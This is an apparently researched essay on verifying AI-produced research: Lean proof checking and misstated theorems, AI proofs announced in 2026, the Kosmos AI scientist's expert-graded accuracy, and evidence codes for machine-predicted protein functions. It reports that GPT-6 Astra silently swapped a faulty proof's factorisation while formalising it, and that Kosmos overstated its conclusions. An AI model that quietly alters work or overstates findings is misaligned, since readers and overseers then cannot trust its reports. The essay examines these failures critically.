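4. Lean's kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, goes through the detailed steps. It accepts the proof only if each one follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier accepted results.

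Whether a proof step is accepted depends on the kernel alone, as Jiang and colleagues explain, so neither a faulty tactic nor a language model that writes nonsense can get a false step accepted. The kernel itself could have a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

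Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. Roughly, these are that two statements which imply each other are equal, that equivalent objects may count as one object, and that one can pick an element from any non-empty collection. Authors can add more, so someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. The placeholder "sorry" marks a gap in a proof, and Lean processes the rest of the file, with a warning, as if the missing proof were there. Added axioms and uses of "sorry" are easy to spot because Lean can list everything a theorem depends on. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, describe the usual rule that a formal proof counts only if it contains no "sorry" and no extra axioms.

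### A correct proof of the wrong statement

No kernel can tell whether a definition matches the ordinary meaning of a word. Here are a definition and a statement in Lean:

```
def IsPrime (p : Nat) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

theorem divides_everything : ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ ∀ n, p ∣ n
```

The first line of a proof file defines a prime as a whole number whose only divisors are 1 and itself, mistakenly including 1. The theorem states that a single prime divides every whole number. This is false under the usual definition of a prime, but 1 divides every whole number, so the checker's kernel accepts a one-line proof. The proof is correct for the definition as written, but it doesn't establish the theorem for primes as usually defined.

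Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, sees more risk in how the theorems in OpenAI's October results were coded than in bugs in Lean.

How much a reader has to check depends on the subject. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude spent eleven days putting a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the result had 13 million lines of code and 30,300 theorems. Anthropic reported that the only Lean humans wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. That line is about whole numbers and their powers, so a reader who understands it can safely ignore the rest. Newer fields can require more checking. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), a paper on the length of logical proofs, had to include its own definitions in the formal version because its author knew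 of no established library for the subject. The author inspected the definitions but warns that they may still contain errors.

### What acceptance leaves open

| Question | Does acceptance settle it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement follow from the axioms? | Yes, barring a bug in the kernel | A second kernel, for reassurance |
| Does the statement mean what readers think? | No | Someone who reads the definitions |
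| Is the written proof in the paper correct? | No | Someone who reads the paper |
| Is the result new? | No | A search of the literature |
| Who deserves credit? | No | A record of who contributed what |
| Why is it true? | No | An explanation that a person can follow |

The misstated Erdős problems show how a statement can differ from what readers expect. A less familiar problem is that a formal proof can differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a faulty proof that factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked the model to write that proof in Lean. It used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the code. Anyone who treated the code as a check on the written proof would have believed a wrong argument.

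Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. An estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. The researchers conclude that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's text, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is in general harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve. This limits automatic translation of arbitrary texts, but a person can still check a single definition.

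The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is impatient with people who use such differences to declare a result false. He considers a Lean proof far more certain than journals normally require. He is right about the theorems, but Bastounis and colleagues are right to criticise the papers, which have contained errors. OSVerify, a checking agent described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. OpenAI also withdrew three of its October manuscripts within days because of a sign error, and revised fourteen.

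### VP and VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later. The conjecture compares two functions of a matrix, a square table of numbers. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger matrix, each product multiplies one entry from every row, with no two from the same column. The permanent adds up all the possible products, of which a 13 × 13 matrix has more than six billion. The determinant adds up the same products after giving half of them a minus sign.

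The minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts, so a circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant of an n × n matrix in a polynomial number of steps, meaning at most some fixed power of n. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the conjecture's two classes. VP contains the families of polynomials with modest degree and number of variables that have circuits of polynomial size. VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials, and the permanent is among its hardest members. If the permanent has no polynomial-size circuit, the two classes differ.

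Anthropic's paper proves that the permanent needs a circuit of size at least 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. A fixed power n^k equals 2^(k·log n), and c·(log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k·log n for every k, so no circuit of polynomial size can compute the permanent. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but leads to the same conclusion. Both bounds hold in every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. The best known circuits have size about 2^n, so the smallest possible size is still unknown. Whether P equals NP also remains unknown.

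*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's 70-page paper came with 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's with 440,000. In an unusually good label, Anthropic stated in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof" and that Lean doesn't establish whether the formal statements capture everything in the paper. The result was a discovery on the day it appeared, since it was true, new and had a proof.

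The two releases also support each other on whether the formal definitions are correct, which Lean can't check. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes the proofs as independent. If each company wrote its own definitions of a circuit and of the permanent, an error in one set would probably not appear in the other.

### The invariant subspace problem

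On 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles a decades-old question about Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator transforms such a space without stretching any vector by more than a fixed factor. An invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every such operator has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. "Closed" means that the subspace contains the limit of any converging sequence of its points. (The question concerns complex, infinite-dimensional spaces that are separable, meaning not too large.)

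The answer is no. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines how Claude built an operator with no such subspace. The construction joins ever larger finite-dimensional spaces, each with an operator that sends every vector to zero when applied enough times. Small perturbations then make it possible to take a limit, which gives an operator on an infinite-dimensional space. Antipov notes in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) that the paper is five pages long.

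As with the statement about primes, a missing condition would change this problem. If a formal statement left out the word "closed", the answer would be an easy yes. When you apply the operator repeatedly to any non-zero vector, the finite combinations of that vector and the results form an invariant subspace that is too small to be the whole space. Someone who forgot one word could therefore have got a valid Lean proof of the opposite answer. The website Go Check Yourself (2026) tested for this in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample*. The formal statement requires closed subspaces, and Claude's proof fails to compile without that condition.

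The audit also rebuilt the proof from its source files, found no "sorry" and only the three standard axioms, and ran the proof through three kernels written in different languages. Go Check Yourself is a little-known site, but its reputation matters less than usual because anyone with the files can repeat the test.

Two preprints from 2023, by Per Enflo and Charles Neville, had claimed that every such operator has a closed invariant subspace. The counterexample contradicts both claims, so neither was a discovery. As well as the computer check, Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the new proof, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of it the same month.

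### Credit for earlier human work

In August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with Lean proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that researchers in the field then suggested that important ideas in the results might have come from their own unpublished work.

Such a complaint bears on how much of the work was new, not on whether the theorems are true. A reader who sees only "proved by OpenAI" may credit the system with ideas that other people had first, and a checker has no record of who had them first. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes a more bitter dispute over OpenAI's September proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was collaborating on related problems, hurriedly published his own results along with a complaint about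 OpenAI's conduct.

Yuen, by contrast, was pleased in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that another OpenAI proof started where his own 2016 paper had stopped. He had not yet digested the argument but presumed it was correct because there was supposedly a Lean version.

### Whose name goes on the proof

OpenAI signs such papers as a company. Anthropic's paper on VP and VNP has the byline "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC" and no human names. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

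Some authors sign under their own names and disclose in detail what AI contributed. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* attributes its main ideas and core proof to GPT-5.6 Sol and lists the sections affected. It says that Claude produced the Lean code and that the author drafted the introduction. The sole author verified everything and takes full responsibility. In a paper on a fast algorithm for networks, which Aaronson quotes, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song also write that AI generated the main ideas entirely, and that they then verified and simplified the result.

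A byline has to identify both the source of the ideas and someone who answers for them. "Claude" identifies the source and "OpenAI" partly identifies both, but readers can't tell from either name which person to ask about a mistake. A paper under human names alone identifies who is responsible, but not the source of the ideas if its authors don't mention the model. The associativity paper identifies the two separately, and it is compatible with the Leiden position that only people should receive credit.

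### Tymoczko, Burge and the unread proof

Philosophers were arguing about computer-assisted proofs long before Lean. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem themselves to a large but finite number of cases, then used a computer to check them with calculations too long for anyone to follow.

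Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, held that a proof is convincing, formalizable, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. Nobody had surveyed the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem therefore changed the meaning of "proof" and let a kind of experiment into mathematics, because part of the evidence was the result of a computer run. He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose early proofs people could follow, but whose later ones they came to accept only because he said so.

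Tyler Burge (1998) replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* that relying on a computer need not turn mathematical knowledge into empirical knowledge. Someone who works through a long proof by hand also relies on memory and notes, but the result is not considered empirical. Burge distinguishes justification, the reasons a person can give, from entitlement, a warrant a person can have without being able to state it. He holds that people are entitled to accept what a seemingly rational source presents as true unless they have grounds for doubt. On this view, a computer can be such a source, and reading its screen gives access to the theorem without being part of the evidence for it.

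The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder test than either philosopher had. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had found it with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for any person to read. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean reported "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

Burge's entitlement doesn't extend to Claude's word alone, because language models are known to produce false claims, which is a ground for doubt. The entitlement applies much better to the kernel. Claude also differs from Simon, since nobody has to believe the proof because Claude wrote it. Yet mathematicians don't act as if they had a default right to trust the kernel. They rebuild the code, list the axioms, run other kernels and record the version numbers so that others can repeat the test, which looks much like the experimental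 practice Tymoczko described. Burge seems right that people can know a theorem from a computer-checked proof, and Tymoczko seems right that the work supporting this knowledge is now experimental.

Readers of Appel and Haken's 1976 proof could follow the human strategy but had to trust programs written for that one problem. A formal version in another proof assistant, Rocq, later removed most of that worry. With the Riemann hypothesis, the program that readers must trust is small and widely tested, but the strategy is hard to find in the code.

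### Is a proof that nobody understands any use?

The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about why something is true, and that this proof doesn't explain that at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the former mathematician David Bessis had argued more generally in May that mathematicians value proofs for the insight they give, and that a Lean proof people can't parse may give none. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat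 by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician with a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand similarly said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's version.

One reply is that it is useful to know whether a statement is true, even without understanding why. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of it would remove that assumption from all of them. A counterexample to the claim that every Hilbert-space operator has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace would save mathematicians from trying to prove it.

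Others reply that understanding may come later. In a letter that Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge expects the argument to be "massively simplified, likely immediately". François Charton, an engineer at the start-up AxiomMath, told Physics World that software can translate Lean proofs back into sketches and lemmas that people can work with. Gasarch reports that Claude has already produced a clearer account of a hard-to-read OpenAI proof, at Lance Fortnow's request. Gasarch expects people to write enlightening versions of the new proofs too, but slowly.

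So far the evidence for this second reply comes mostly from short proofs. Badea explained a five-page paper within days, and Aaronson could describe the general method of the VP and VNP proofs after one day, but nobody has done anything comparable for 17 million lines. Translation out of Lean also has the problem that Bastounis and colleagues found in translation into it. The kernel has checked only the code, so a clear and persuasive English explanation of why the theorem holds could still be wrong.

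## Reports written by the AI scientist Kosmos

A person has to check a claim about mouse brains or solar cells against the data, the code or the literature, because no program can check it as Lean checks a proof. Kosmos, built by Edison Scientific, is a useful case because its developers attached a source to every statement and then asked experts how many were right.

### From a dataset to a report

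Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a run roughly as follows:

1. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, such as finding the chemical changes that protect a cooled brain.
2. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel. Data analysis agents write and run code, while literature agents search for papers and read them.
3. Summaries of the results go into a "world model", a structured store of what the run has found so far.
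4. Kosmos uses the store to choose the next tasks, and the cycle repeats for up to 12 hours.
5. When the system judges that it has met the objective, it writes up its main findings. Every statement cites either a paper or a Jupyter notebook, which is a file that holds code together with its output.

In an average run, Kosmos executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Academic groups that worked with the company estimated that a 20-cycle run was equivalent to about six months of their own work.

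The citations record where each claim came from. If a notebook contains a mistake, a reader can follow the citation to the notebook but must open it to find the mistake. A typical report has three or four narratives with about 25 claims each, so few readers will open every cited notebook.

### The accuracy test

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, literature, or a synthesis that interprets the two. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted. They couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves. If an expert was unsure because a statement was badly worded, the team clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, so a few statements may have been clearer in the test than in the report.

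| Type of statement | What the expert had to do | Upheld | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Reproduce the central point from the dataset | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | Find support in published papers | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Synthesis | Judge whether the inference was reasonable | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

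The counts follow from the percentages because only one way of dividing 102 statements into three groups matches them all. The intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, show which underlying rates fit the counts reasonably well. The interval for synthesis is very wide, from about one in three to three in four. The gap between synthesis and data analysis is probably real, because a result at least this unlikely would turn up only about 2 per cent of the time if the two types were equally reliable. But all the statements came from three reports, and errors within a report may be related, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the table shows.

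The 57.9% is also a generous estimate of the accuracy of synthesis statements, because experts were instructed to assume that the context was correct and to judge only whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference from it. If a synthesis rests on a single data-analysis statement and the errors are independent, the chance that both the premise and the inference hold is 0.855 × 0.579, or about one half.

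The overall figure of 79.4% therefore mixes different standards, and it depends on how many statements of each type were in the sample. It describes a report's supporting sentences better than its conclusion, which is usually a synthesis and is the part that people will repeat. At that rate, a report with 75 to 100 claims contains roughly 15 to 20 wrong ones, but readers can't tell from the figure which ones they are, and all of them have citations.

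### Why synthesis fails most often

One of the datasets came from a study of hypothermia at Washington University in St. Louis. Researchers activated neurons that regulate body temperature in mice. The mice that cooled down had smaller brain injuries, but those kept warm despite the activation did not. Kosmos received measurements of small molecules from 17 brains, including those of untreated controls.

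Kosmos found that the building blocks of nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, had become scarcer in the cooled brains, while certain finished nucleotides had become more plentiful. Cells would produce this pattern if they were recycling old parts, a process called salvage. Cells can also make nucleotides from scratch, but Kosmos ruled this out because it found no strong correlation between the finished nucleotides and the raw materials for making them.

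The data can't settle this because they show the amount of each molecule at one moment, and the claim is about how fast cells were making it. The amount also depends on how fast the molecule is removed. Mitchener and colleagues accept that the conclusion is not definitive without measurements over time. It is an inference to the best explanation, and a rival explanation also fits the data. The conclusion could therefore be wrong even if every sentence leading up to it (on the levels, the missing correlation and the published work on salvage) is correct.

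An expert rejected another synthesis from the same dataset for a similar reason. The share of one type of membrane fat was 0.310 in the cooled mice and 0.300 in the warm ones, and Kosmos interpreted the difference as a mechanism for adapting to cold. The controls fell between the two groups and did not differ significantly from either. The expert saw no evidence that so small a change would affect how a membrane works. Mitchener and colleagues think that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and they report that evaluators found its claims too strong.

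Synthesis worked better when the experiment's design could distinguish between possible explanations. Kosmos observed that the levels of two substances rose together only in the cooled mice, and concluded that temperature was responsible, not just the activated neurons. An expert agreed, because both groups had the same neurons activated but differed in temperature.

In one of the data analysis errors, the agent mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a weak correlation look strong. A reader can find a mistake like that by opening the notebook, but a bad synthesis is harder to trace because the faulty step isn't in any of its sources, which may all be accurate.

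### Seven announced discoveries

Mitchener and colleagues present seven "discoveries", of which they say three reproduce findings people had already made and four are new contributions. Under the strict definition of "discovery", most of the seven need a different label or more than one label.

| Subject | Announced as | More exact label |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry of cooled mouse brains | Reproduction | Rediscovered, apart from the claim about synthesis |
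| Humidity and solar cells | Reproduction | Rediscovered, plus one small new finding |
| Statistics of neural wiring | Reproduction | Rediscovered |
| The protein SOD2 and scarring of the heart | New support for a known link | Inferred, with an unsupported mechanism |
| A genetic variant that protects against diabetes | New support for a known link | Hypothesis |
| Order of events in Alzheimer's disease | New method | Invented method, with an inferred result |
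| Loss of neurons in ageing brains | New finding | Inferred pattern, hypothetical mechanism |

The reproductions are mainly evidence about Kosmos, since people already had the answers. In the wiring study, the answer had been online since February 2025 and may have been in the training data. The team found no sign that Kosmos had looked it up, and a rerun with models trained before that date gave the same main results. One of Kosmos's statistical tests wrongly rejected a similarity between species that the human researchers had found. Some of its fitted values made no sense because they put the centre of a distribution far below any observed value, and the researchers left them out of the comparison.

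The solar cell run produced one finding that the original team had not reported: the current from the cells falls linearly as the amount of solvent vapour during manufacture rises. The researchers later confirmed this with their own fit. The finding rests on only 23 devices, and the confirmation seems to use devices from the same study, so other cells may behave differently. Even so, this narrow claim has about the strongest case of any in the paper for being called "discovered", although the run was presented as a reproduction.

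For the heart study, Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation, a method that treats inherited differences in a protein's level as a natural experiment. People whose genes gave them more SOD2 showed less sign of scarring. A human analysis of the same data agreed on 31 of 32 proteins and also ranked SOD2 first, so the laboratory may already have known the result, although it was new to the literature. Kosmos also proposed a mechanism in which a genetic variant disrupts a binding site, but current databases predict no such site at that position. One heading in the paper calls SOD2 a "driver" of scarring, which a hurried reader could take to mean that SOD2 increases scarring, the opposite of the result.

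In the diabetes study, Kosmos ranked genetic variants with a scoring formula and built an explanation around the top one. One step in that explanation relies on a p-value of 0.042, the only significant result from a search of several databases for 12 regulatory proteins. A search of that size often produces one such value by chance. Mitchener and colleagues write that Kosmos devised the formula "without explicit instruction". But the prompt, which they print in a supplement, included instructions to rank variants by agreement between data types, experimental evidence and the probability of causing the effect. People had therefore supplied most of the components of the formula Kosmos chose.

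The Alzheimer's study presents a method for finding the point at which a group of proteins begins to decline faster. Such breakpoint models are common, and the claim of novelty covers only this biological use. Assessing the claim means checking whether the method works and whether anyone had used it this way before. Humans also shaped the result. They let Kosmos run for 35 cycles, preferred the account it had given after the eighth, and wrote new titles and summaries for the final report.

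The finding about ageing neurons is the one that Mitchener and colleagues say no human researcher had identified. Enzymes called flippases keep a certain fat on the inner side of a cell's membrane, and when the fat appears on the outside, it signals immune cells in the brain to eat the cell. In a vulnerable region of ageing mouse brains, Kosmos found that flippase genes were less active in neurons and that genes for engulfing cells were more active in immune cells. Edison's own analysis agent found the same pattern in data from people with Alzheimer's disease and, more weakly, in another group's mouse data. These checks measured only gene activity, not the fat on the cell surface or immune cells eating neurons. If the pattern holds up, Kosmos discovered it, but the proposed mechanism, that ageing neurons expose the fat and are then eaten, is still a hypothesis.

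### An outside audit

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced about radiation biology. They checked whether each proposed set of genes predicted the outcome. They also drew thousands of genes or gene sets at random from the same data and counted how many did at least as well.

| Hypothesis | Result | Random choices that did as well |
|---|---|---|
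| Activity of DNA-repair genes before radiation predicts the response of the p53 system | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far one group of genes shuts down | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far another group switches on | Correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% |
| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | Right order for 61.3% of comparable pairs of patients | 1.7% for the ordering, 37.4% for the size of the effect |

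Nusrat and Nusrat count one success (CDO1), one failure (p53) and one unclear result (the prostate score). OGT and CDO1 were part of a single hypothesis, so counting each claim separately adds a second failure (OGT).

Two of the verdicts are stronger than the evidence. The audit calls the p53 hypothesis false, but "unsupported" would be more accurate. With only four cell lines, even a perfect match or a perfect reversal would turn up by chance one time in twelve, so this dataset could hardly have confirmed the hypothesis and can't refute it.

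Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they tested the successful claim, about CDO1, on the same data that Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because its correlation was high, a high correlation in the same data is unsurprising. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did as well or better, so a search through thousands of genes should turn up some like it. The comparison shows that the correlation is unusual, but researchers would need a new set of cell lines to confirm that it is real, and an experiment that changes CDO1 to establish whether the gene affects the response.

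### What the evidence licenses

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes a rule for such cases. A claim has four parts: a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary (the cells, patients or conditions it covers) and a mode, such as "possible" or "demonstrated". Each claim requires a certain amount and kind of support, and the evidence supplies some. In simplified notation:

```
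E licenses C  if and only if  Support(E, C) covers Required(C)
```

Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. A licence is a form of warrant that researchers may have to withdraw later. When a claim goes beyond its support, Li calls the gap "epistemic debt". Researchers can clear this debt by collecting more evidence or by weakening or narrowing the claim.

Li proposes seven levels for reporting claims. At L0, an AI system has only proposed the claim. At the next three levels, the claim has support from a model (L1), from one experimental system (L2) or from independent data or experiments (L3). L4 is a causal mechanism that holds up under intervention, L5 is a regularity across many conditions, and L6 is a use in medicine or engineering. Li says each claim should also come with a "paired non-claim", a stronger statement that the evidence does not support. One of Li's examples is A-Lab,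 a robotic laboratory that many people credited with discovering 43 new materials. Li instead says that A-Lab made and characterised a set of target compounds, and that their novelty depends on further checks.

The ladder works well for the ageing neurons. The pattern of gene activity is at about L3, the mechanism would need L4, and it is easy to write the non-claim that nobody has shown that immune cells remove these neurons because flippases decline. The ladder fits the SOD2 claim less well. Mendelian randomisation provides some of the causal evidence required for L4, but the claim hasn't clearly reached L3 because the human and machine analyses used the same data. Li's fuller scheme avoids this problem by listing aspects of support separately, including independence, reproducibility and causal identification, but it is harder to take in than a single level.

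Li also applies the rule to what a title or press release implies. Each sentence about SOD2 may be cautious enough, but the heading "driver" and the word "discovery" suggest a stronger claim. The main weakness is that every field has to decide how much support a claim requires. Li's framework is conceptual and untested, so two careful reviewers might well accept different claims based on the same evidence.

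### A status that stays with the claim

Yang and colleagues would record each claim's status in the research record. A claim could be labelled as speculative, supported by observation, upheld in a limited intervention, independently replicated, or valid only within a stated range. Each observation would link to the procedure that produced it, and each revision to the evidence that prompted it. The record would separate predictions from measurements and keep rejected ideas and human edits.

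Such a record would have helped readers of the Kosmos paper. It would have attached the diabetes prompt, the rewritten Alzheimer's summaries, and the solar cell prompt's warning that Kosmos had previously miscalculated a performance measure to the claims they affected. Mitchener and colleagues disclose all of this, but in the methods and supplement, far from the list of discoveries.

The statuses are coarse. CDO1 and the flippase pattern both have observational support, but the support for one comes from a single dataset and for the other from several. Readers need the links to tell them apart, and the links are easily lost when someone copies the claim into a news story.

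### Blueprints

Kosmos attaches sources to statements but has no separate place for the reasoning that connects them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) proposes recording that reasoning in a "blueprint", a diagram that accompanies a paper. Its boxes hold claims, evidence, assumptions, definitions, open questions and risks, each with a status, and its arrows show which boxes support or contradict others. Another type of box holds arguments in which several premises support a conclusion only when taken together.

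A blueprint of the disputed step in the hypothermia study might contain these boxes:

- **Claim:** the cooled brains recycled nucleotides and did not make more from scratch. *Status: stated.*
- **Evidence:** building blocks fell and finished nucleotides rose. *Status: verified.*
- **Evidence:** finished nucleotides did not correlate strongly with the raw materials. *Status: cited.*
- **Assumption:** amounts at one moment reveal how fast cells make a molecule. *Status: questioned.*
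- **Risk:** the dataset has no measurements over time. *Status: noted.*

The weak assumption now has its own box, so a reviewer who knows about metabolism can challenge it without reading the rest. But somebody had to think of the assumption first. Ma's prototype automatically warns users when, for example, a claim marked "supported" has no support or an argument is circular. Neither warning would appear here, because the claim has two pieces of evidence and the argument isn't circular.

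Ma concedes that an author can hide the difficult part of an argument inside one large box in a blueprint, and that an AI system can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Drawing a blueprint also takes work, and Ma describes the idea that blueprints save reviewers effort as a hypothesis that nobody has fully tested.

The blueprint idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to plan long Lean proofs, where Lean's kernel checks whether each step is proved. In Ma's version, "supported" is only the author's opinion until a reviewer examines it. If Kosmos filled in its own blueprint, that opinion would be Kosmos's, and the experts upheld 11 of its 19 synthesis statements.

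## Machine-predicted protein functions and their evidence codes

Biologists were labelling machine-made claims long before Kosmos. A protein's function is the job it does in a cell, such as speeding up a chemical reaction. Sequencing machines read genes far faster than laboratories can test what the corresponding proteins do, so most statements about protein function are predictions. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates ranging from less than 0.5% to 15% for the share of proteins in UniProtKB, the most widely used database of protein functions, that have a link to experimental data. Biologists attach a short code to each statement to show what type of evidence supports it, so that readers can tell predictions from measurements.

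### The Gene Ontology codes

The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes and their products do. An annotation links one gene to one term, such as "protein kinase activity", and includes an evidence code. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts the codes into six families:

| Family | What supports the annotation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | A paper reports an experiment on the gene or its product | IDA (direct assay), IMP (mutant phenotype), IEP (expression pattern) |
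| Phylogenetic | A model of where related genes gained or lost the function during evolution | IBA (ancestor), IKR (key residues) |
| Computational | An analysis of the sequence or other data, with varying input from a curator | ISS (sequence or structural similarity), IGC (genomic context) |
| Author statement | A statement in a paper | TAS (traceable), NAS (non-traceable) |
| Curator statement | A curator's judgement that fits no other code | IC (inferred by curator) |
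| Electronic | An automatic method, with no manual review of the annotation | IEA (electronic annotation) |

For example, if researchers stain a cell with fluorescent antibodies and see a protein in the nucleus, the annotation "nucleus" gets the code IDA. Experiments that measure many genes at once have separate codes.

Even the experimental codes have names that begin "Inferred from". This is accurate, because when researchers see that a mutant without a gene stops growing, they infer what the gene does.

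### Annotations that nobody reviewed one by one

The code IEA means that nobody has reviewed the individual annotation, although biologists have usually assessed the method. Three methods produce most of these annotations:

- **Family signatures.** Curators link a Gene Ontology term to a statistical model of a protein family. Software then gives the term to every protein whose sequence matches the model well enough.
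- **Translation between vocabularies.** Software converts keywords and enzyme numbers in UniProt into the matching Gene Ontology terms.
- **Copying between species.** If two species each have exactly one gene descended from the same ancestral gene, software copies the experimental findings about one to the other.

A curator's judgement about a whole family doesn't count as human review of one protein's annotation. The Consortium adds that readers generally can't trace such an annotation back to an experiment.

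The European Bioinformatics Institute runs a large database of these annotations, and its *About GOA* puts the share that are electronic at more than 99%. Each electronic annotation has a code for the automatic method, a reference to a description of that method, and a field with further details of the source. Readers can use these to find out how the software works, but not whether its prediction about a particular protein is right.

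### Reviewed and unreviewed entries

*UniProt* (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024) describes the two sections of UniProtKB. An expert curator has added and evaluated the information in each entry of the reviewed section, Swiss-Prot. Automated systems supply the annotations in the unreviewed section, TrEMBL.

UniProt (2026) counted 574,627 reviewed and 202,556,314 unreviewed entries in its January release, so curators had reviewed about 0.28% of the total. UniProt was then removing most proteins that did not belong to a representative set for their species, as its *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) explains. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, found about 141 million entries marked to stay. In November, UniProt (2026) counted 576,073 reviewed entries, roughly 0.4% of those 141 million. Nearly all of the increase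 in the share came from deleting unreviewed entries.

A reviewed entry can still contain predictions. UniProt also rates the evidence that each protein exists, and for 66.9% of the reviewed entries that evidence is homology, meaning a resemblance to a known protein that suggests common ancestry. Only 21.2% have direct evidence of the protein itself. These figures show that curators review inferences as well as experiments, though they don't measure how well the proteins' functions are known.

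Within an entry, tags in a machine-readable format give the source of individual statements. A typical tag looks like this:

```
{ECO:0000269|PubMed:12214233}
```

Each evidence label contains a code for the type of evidence and identifies a paper in PubMed, an index of medical and biological literature. If a statement comes from a rule instead, the label links to that rule. UniProt (2015) explains the rules with an imaginary example in which one set of conditions marks a shape as a purple quadrilateral and further conditions mark some of those shapes as squares. Expert curators write and check the rules before use.

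Another UniProt system learns rules from existing annotations. Bateman and colleagues report that one update to it produced 9,141 new rules and almost 120 million new predictions. No team of curators could read that many predictions, so UniProt needs a label for those that no curator has read.

### Names written by ProtNLM

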